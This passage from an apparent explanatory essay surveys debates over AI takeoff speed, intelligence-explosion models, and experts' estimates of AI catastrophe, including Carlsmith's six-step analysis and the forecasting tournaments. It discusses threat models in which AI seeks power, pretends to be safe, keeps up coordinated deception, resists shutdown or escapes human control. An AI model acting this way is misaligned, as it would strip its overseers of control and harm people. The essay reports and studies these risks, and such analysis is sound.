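| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

When *r* is 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so in reality some limit the model omits must stop the process. Christiano's sequence of 12, 6 and 3 months shrinks faster than any row here. In this model, that would happen only if ideas didn't get harder to find at all, though extra hardware could also contribute.

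Davidson's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. These are years of progress at recent rates, which include gains from new hardware. The paper calls its model extremely basic and expresses little confidence in the exact numbers. If they are roughly right, the acceleration would be dramatic but would take months rather than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

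The main objection is that AI companies test new ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a free machine. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a standard economic formula that gives computing power a weight of two-thirds and labour a weight of one-third. Doubling the number of researchers while the hardware stays fixed then multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This cuts the effective *r* to about a third of its original value, so an *r* of 2 would fall to 0.67 and progress would slow down.

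That formula assumes a particular trade-off between thinking and experimenting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the trade-off with two models, which give opposite results. In the baseline model, labour can replace computing power fairly easily, so enough clever AI researchers could make progress with fewer experiments. In the second model, which focuses on experiments near the scale of the largest AI systems, labour is a poor substitute, so a shortage of computing power limits progress.

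Nobody yet knows which model is closer to the truth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that diminishing returns alone probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, though the data are limited. But software can't produce an explosion by itself if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The paper concludes that the productivity gains from automating AI research haven't reached the level needed to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

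This makes the reports of faster progress in 2025 and 2026 hard to interpret. Rising test scores aren't enough to estimate *r*, because companies have been adding hardware as well as improving their software. The share of research that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds research up. If AI did 80% of the tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most five times faster. The September paper finds that such bottlenecks needn't prevent an explosion if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough.

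Experiments that change one input at a time would give better evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and separating out the gains that come from better data. The results would support Davidson if teams with better AI assistants but no extra hardware kept speeding up, and his critics if those teams soon stalled.

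### What would count as confirmation

Christiano would feel vindicated by several years of rapid growth that clearly came from automation. In the discussion of the Olympiad wager, he gave a 25% chance of the economy growing by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. This condition is easier to meet than his original test, because four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%. He would concede if growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next. He would also be astonished if a company that had spent $1 billion on a technology suddenly earned $100 billion a year from it.

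Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's story. His own story would be confirmed if an AI could take over the world before any system much like it had earned a fortune, but nobody could observe that safely. He thought that in some scenarios people might declare him right about six months before the end, and Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months. Hanson would look for very fast growth shared by many firms and countries.

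The world economy still shows no such acceleration. Even if growth jumped to 19% tomorrow, the first four-year doubling wouldn't be complete until late 2030. So anyone who expects AI to be doubling the economy every year before then is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if AI itself improves smoothly. Some critics of the test add that an AI could escape human control before it had much effect on output, in which case people would get no warning from growth figures.

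The earliest signs of a gradual takeoff may appear inside AI companies rather than in the wider economy. In a 2023 model, Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. He gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the world's mental work to all of it within three years. AI research could already be moving much faster by the time ordinary businesses noticed a change.

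People might also see the signs and fail to act on them. Christiano suggested in his essay that everyone would probably already be alarmed by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19, which spread in fairly predictable waves. Rich countries secured their own vaccines but, as he saw it, didn't rush to build more factories to make them. Christiano had worried about this too, writing in 2018 that a slow takeoff would last only a few years and that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

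## How likely do they think catastrophe is, and how do they reach their numbers?

Christiano expects people to get some warning before AI can overpower them, and he gives humanity much better odds than Yudkowsky does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a dozen estimates of the probability of doom, or "p(doom)", from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Yudkowsky above 95% and Christiano at 46%.

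A list like this is hard to interpret because "doom" can mean human extinction, a takeover by AI, or a future much worse than it might have been, and many people don't give a time frame. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, was more exact. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

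### What each estimate refers to

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Close to 100% | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Not stated | 2025 |
| Christiano | 22% | AI takes over | No limit | 2023 |
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals | 100 years | 2020 |
| Carlsmith | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 2022 |
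| Hanson | Under 1% | One hand-coded AI goes from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning | Not stated | 2008 |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", in Grey and Segerie's list | Not stated | Listed in 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | Not stated | 2025 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe | 100 years | 2023 |

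Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has given the same range, 10–20%, for two different events. In December 2024 he gave it as the chance of human extinction within thirty years, and the following April as the chance that AI takes over.

Hanson's figure covers only the sudden takeover he debated with Yudkowsky. He also predicts that artificial life will eventually take over, and if that counted as doom, he would be near the top of the table.

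LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, doubts that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate came from evolution, which AI never went through. Carlsmith's worry doesn't depend on such an urge, because power helps with almost any goal.

Ord has explained his one-in-ten estimate as the product of two guesses. He saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than themselves within a century, and a 20% chance that this would end in disaster.

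In the AI Impacts survey, at least half the researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean. AI Impacts asked a separate group how likely the same outcome was as a result of people failing to control advanced AI. The wording of the question evidently affected the answers, because this group's median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome.

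### How much the definition moves the number

In April 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes because people kept asking him for a single figure. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
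| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from other mass deaths, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

So his answer could be 11% for an AI takeover that kills most people, or 46% for humanity ruining its future. Grey and Segerie's list uses the 46%, which makes him look far more worried than Hinton, although the two men's estimates for a takeover are close.

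News coverage can give more prominence to the higher of two estimates. In a podcast interview, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at up to 50%. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported both figures but put the 50% in its headline.

Christiano warned readers not to take any of these numbers as precise. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

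His figures also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he thought the 15% would rise to about 50%. For a donor, this gap of about 35 percentage points matters more than either number, because it is his implied estimate of how much all prevention work reduces the risk.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith focused on AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, business strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. He broke the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

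| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
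| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the third step reflects a modest standard of safety, under which an AI can have imperfect goals as long as it doesn't seek power in any situation it actually meets. Carlsmith thought testing would reveal many problems and companies would have reasons to avoid risky systems. But an AI might pretend to be safe, and competition might tempt people to use risky ones anyway.

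He was more pessimistic about the fourth step, because he expected some developers to be reckless and others to follow them. The fifth step is a big jump, because a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and a disaster on that scale might provoke bans, recalls or international agreements. Carlsmith pointed out that accidents had led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too far. But governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it.

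Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who reviewed the report, gave even the last step a probability of only 80%, because he thought people might have done better to hand power to the AI systems deliberately. Together, his probabilities for the six steps gave an overall estimate of 3.5%.

Small changes to each probability change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own high and low guesses gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen above 10%.

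### Too many steps, or too good a story?

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, thought that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps had pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who want to sound reasonable tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky had named this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

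Carlsmith had also published a three-step version, which gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%, about the same total as the six-step version. Soares put his own numbers into both. He got 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake himself.

Mathematically, multiplying the steps' individual probabilities gives the wrong answer if the steps share a cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who doesn't know which is true should give each step, considered alone, a 50% chance. Multiplying the three 50% chances gives 12.5%, but the chance of all three steps happening is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step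 has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

Carlsmith had tried to allow for this by estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones were true. In reply to Soares, he said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth step, because a world that had let AI do a trillion dollars of damage might also fail to stop it from going further. But he saw little connection between other steps, such as how soon people can build advanced AI and how hard it is to control.

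Soares also showed that the result can depend on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as requiring several conditions. He supposed that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without meeting all three, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and a short time might be enough.

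In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland thought that asking how a catastrophe might happen leads to lower estimates than asking how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that gets to 2070 without a disaster may still not have reached that state.

In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answered the charge of multiplying too many probabilities by saying that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true. Multiplying is the right method when a claim requires many separate events, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

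A good story can also make each step seem too likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding an invasion can only make the prediction less likely. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

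If this effect makes someone overestimate the probability of each of six steps by a fifth, the product is three times too high. Carlsmith was similarly suspicious of his own argument, because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and he expected most such visions of the future to be wrong. He also noted that most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI, which probably affected his judgement in ways he couldn't correct.

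Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, allowed for wide uncertainty at each step and reached a best estimate of about 1.6%. He concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. Even if he is right, a donor calculating expected utility needs the average of the possible risks, which can be much higher. For example, if you think there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the risk is probably small, but the average is 12.6%.

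We can't tell from either kind of bias whether 5% is too low or too high, so Soares needed other reasons for 95%. He thought a sufficiently intelligent AI could, for instance, design microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He also thought training was very unlikely to give such an AI the goals its makers wanted.

### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares set out these views for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, which is why they want a worldwide ban. Someone who put the risk at 95% if superintelligence is built this way, but saw a 50% chance that a ban would prevent this, would have an overall estimate of 47.5%.

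Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't design an AI's goals. They train it until it performs well, without understanding what happens inside it.
2. Training an AI to succeed at long and difficult tasks produces something that pursues goals persistently and finds ways around obstacles.
3. Those goals won't be the ones its makers had in mind. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners with no energy in them.
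4. Very few of the goals an AI might end up with are best served by keeping humans alive and free. People use resources the AI could use, and they might build a rival to it.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. Nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make against an amateur, but anyone can predict who will win.
6. People can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. The methods then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough.

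Many people who worry about AI reject the near-certainty. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He multiplies five estimates: a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can defeat humanity. He adds a chance of about 8% that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

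His estimate is open to Soares's objection about shared causes, because better methods may well fail on the same problems as ordinary training. But using five steps didn't guarantee a low number, since five steps at 90% each would give 59%. He got 2.6% because he is optimistic about training, research and the response to near misses.

Carlsmith had already questioned the comparison with evolution in his replies to Soares. Developers, unlike evolution, can look at what they are producing and try to avoid a particular mistake. He also objected to imagining a single moment when people switch on an AI and hope for the best. Companies usually release a system to a limited group, see what goes wrong, and change or withdraw it.

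Soares expected people to learn too little in time. He thought an AI able to do trillions of dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so there would be few disasters between those two levels. He also didn't expect people to respond well to a disaster they survived, since the coronavirus pandemic hadn't led to a worldwide ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly persuasive, but he thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans, and perhaps to threats to bomb data centres.

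Other critics dispute the claim that an AI that wants something would seize power to get it. Thorstad observed in 2023 that more power would help almost any agent, including a toddler or a toad, get what it wants, but that most agents don't try to overthrow humanity. One of Carlsmith's reviewers thought people would correct most failures unless many AI systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time or one system improved very suddenly. A takeover also might not kill everyone. Christiano estimates that most people would survive in half of the cases where AI takes over.

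These objections don't show that the danger is small, but anyone nearly certain of catastrophe must think it very unlikely that any of them is right. Someone who gives ordinary training even a one-in-five chance of making a superintelligence safe enough can't put the risk above 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the chance is far lower. Their case rests on predictions about how minds more capable than any yet built will behave, and experts interpret the same evidence very differently.

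### Are the numbers any use to governments?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that officials should ignore all estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the estimate is about AI.

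Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on the forecaster's judgement, because there are no earlier cases to count. Scientists can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a very large one should strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. In one forecasting tournament, the experts' higher estimates were at least a hundred times the lower estimates of skilled general forecasters.

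They think a good record of predicting other events doesn't help much. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the two forecasters predicted events of every degree of likelihood, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

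A test that used only rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates are probably too high, because if they were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening. But Narayanan and Kapoor could still reasonably reply that someone who can predict bankruptcies or elections may have no special insight into AI.

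They also give reasons to expect exaggerated estimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Their argument about scoring is less convincing. They think forecasters will choose a figure near the top of their range because a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says an event is impossible and turns out to be wrong. But the rule rewards people for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, which is the right number for calculating expected utility.

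Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download, but not to people making the forecasts. They think a government should give the public good reasons when it limits people's freedom, and that a guess is not a good enough reason. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

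One reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which nobody can calculate from past cases either. Another noted that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single p(doom) doesn't measure. Christiano tries to estimate this with his 15% and 50% figures, but they are no better grounded than his others.

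Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in forecasts of AI's measurable progress, but even these can be badly wrong. According to Grey and Segerie, skilled forecasters predicted in 2021 that the best AI would solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%.

Carlsmith gave numbers anyway because they make disagreement easier to follow. If he had written only that the risk was "significant", Soares might have agreed, and neither would have noticed that their estimates differed by a factor of fifteen. These numbers express what someone believes and imply which bets that person ought to accept, but they don't measure the danger the way a crash rate measures the danger of driving.

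### A low bar for taking warnings seriously

A government can sometimes decide what to do without a reliable probability estimate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price, a co-founder of CSER, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

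His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers didn't need to know which figure was right to see that they should postpone the launch.

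Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this as a rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. He thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the danger from AI has to be extraordinarily confident that the risk is below that limit. He saw no sign that *Nature* had assembled the expertise to justify such confidence.

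The billion-dollar programme from the first section can be used to calculate how high the risk of extinction must be to justify a particular policy. It cut the risk by a thousandth of its level, from 10% to 9.99%, and we can assume it would cut any other level of risk by the same proportion. If governments together are willing to spend $10 million to save a life, about the figure American agencies use, the programme must save an expected 100 of the 8 billion people now alive, which requires a risk of at least 1 in 80,000. A donor who could save lives from malaria at $5,000 each would need it to save an expected 200,000 people, which requires a risk of at least 2.5%. Governments could therefore approve the programme whether they accepted Ord's estimate or LeCun's upper limit, but the donor would have to choose between them.

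Price responds to the objection that AI risk has no objective probabilities. He argues that engineers and officials often have to work with rough and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. He accepts that a low bar for taking risks seriously could admit any sufficiently frightening story, as in Pascal's mugging, so he suggests listening to people with relevant expertise. Several leading AI scientists have warned of an AI catastrophe, and the probabilities they claim are far from tiny.

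The comparison with *Challenger* is weakest on expertise, as Price partly admits. The shuttle's engineers had helped design the part that worried them. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone is an expert on what one would do.

Needing little evidence to investigate a danger also doesn't settle how much people should give up to avoid it. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Hospitals treat many people for suspected heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one could kill the patient, while courts let some guilty people go because punishing the innocent would be worse. Research into how AI might escape control is more like the emergency room, since a false alarm wastes some money and time. Halting AI development over a false alarm would mean giving up far more, so Narayanan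 and Kapoor's demand for better evidence is more persuasive there.

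## Why do the estimates stay apart after people exchange arguments?

Carlsmith and Soares went through the same argument step by step and still ended up with very different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice had people who disagree about the danger from AI discuss it for weeks or months, and their estimates hardly moved either time.

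### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on one of these threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, usually over a year or two. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted participants both to forecast accurately and to give reasons that helped others forecast better.

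*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other threats, but by a much smaller margin.

Experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much in the tournament that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes. The hope had been that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar answers. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant complained that there was less discussion as the tournament went on.

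### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with a much smaller project. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. It also chose 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

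The participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
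| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |

By the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another did so after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

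The two groups seem to disagree despite understanding each other's arguments. In a final survey, members of each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and their descriptions of the other side's arguments closely matched what that side had written. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while one of the worried participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed about the same point.

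The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The project was also a better test of whether sceptics would become worried than of the reverse, because only the sceptics had extra reading and sessions with specialists.

### What would change their minds

The institute and the participants suggested about 250 events that might change people's estimates, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think catastrophe was if it happened. A question is useful only if its answer is uncertain and would change people's estimates.

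The table shows some of the median answers. Without any of these events, the typical worried participant's estimate was about 25% and the typical sceptic's 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
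| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The American economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

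Answering the question about AI copying itself would narrow the gap between the groups the most. The question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do all three things in the row above. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic whose estimate is 0.2% and a worried participant whose estimate is 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would rise only to 0.22% and the worried participant's to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If testers hadn't found them by the end of 2030, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Across both outcomes, the institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

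The expected agreement would come mostly from worried people becoming less worried if nothing happens. Evidence of these abilities would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they thought such evidence very unlikely.

The questions explain so little partly because a low estimate limits how likely someone can expect a large increase to be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would make the risk more than 0.1%. The institute also asked about each event separately, and several surprises in a row might change people's minds more than any one of them. Most of the answers were forecasts made in about ten minutes.

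### The next thousand years

The two groups did disagree about the next few years. The worried group saw a 65% chance that, by 2030, researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of AI seeking things like self-preservation as a means to other goals, and the sceptics saw a 14% chance. But the median participant in each group said these demonstrations wouldn't change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe at all.

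They agreed more about the distant future. The institute asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them happens in each period:

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
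| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as with self-driving cars, and thought robots would take longer to develop than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

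The two groups gave similar totals for the next thousand years but disagreed widely about extinction. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%, 600 times lower. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse by 2100, compared with the worried group's 2%. The difference over extinction is the one that matters for an argument that depends on losing all future generations.

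Some of this disagreement comes from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One sceptic asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. Worried participants gave the familiar answer that an AI could kill people without wanting to.

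The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would cut the worried group's estimate to 2% but leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics put little weight on theory about systems nobody has built, and wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

Even a dramatic event might not settle much of the disagreement. The institute asked about world economic growth of more than 15% in any year before 2070. The worried group gave this a 43% chance, and the sceptics gave it 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

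### Tools and agents again

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers fell into two loose groups. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own tended to think warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued over much the same distinction in 2012.

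The groups overlapped, though. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Many of the experts knew little about AI safety research. Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

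Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the survey, and they could account for much of the correlation.

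The sceptics in the 2023 project are a problem for this explanation too. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could describe instrumental convergence, and still thought extinction very unlikely. Field also asked respondents to read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. None clearly changed their opinions, although a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test.

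Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied. Those with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

### Facts, forecasts and values

People who disagree about AI might want different things, or they might want the same things but expect different results. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out which by studying 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and others.

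They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including premises the guest had left unstated. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, even when the two guests had never met, and looked for the points where each pair first parted ways. The models sorted these into five types:

| Type of disagreement | Share of disagreements | Share of all premises |
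|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| What words mean | About 4% | About 5% |

Guests often talked about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. In one pairing, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thought good AI systems could contain the harm done by bad ones. Yampolskiy thought there would be no second chance. A larger share of the disagreements about AI companionship were about values, because guests differed on whether a friendship with a machine was worth having.

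Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 project reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. Both studies, however, focused mostly on how likely catastrophe is. Hardly any podcast guests defend extinction, but people who agree about the risk can still disagree about how much future generations count, as Bostrom's critics do. The podcast's guests are also a small and unusual sample. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but this doesn't show that the models classified every disagreement correctly.

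### Whose forecasts have held up?

If one side had predicted recent events much better, that might be a reason to trust its view of the future. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

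| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
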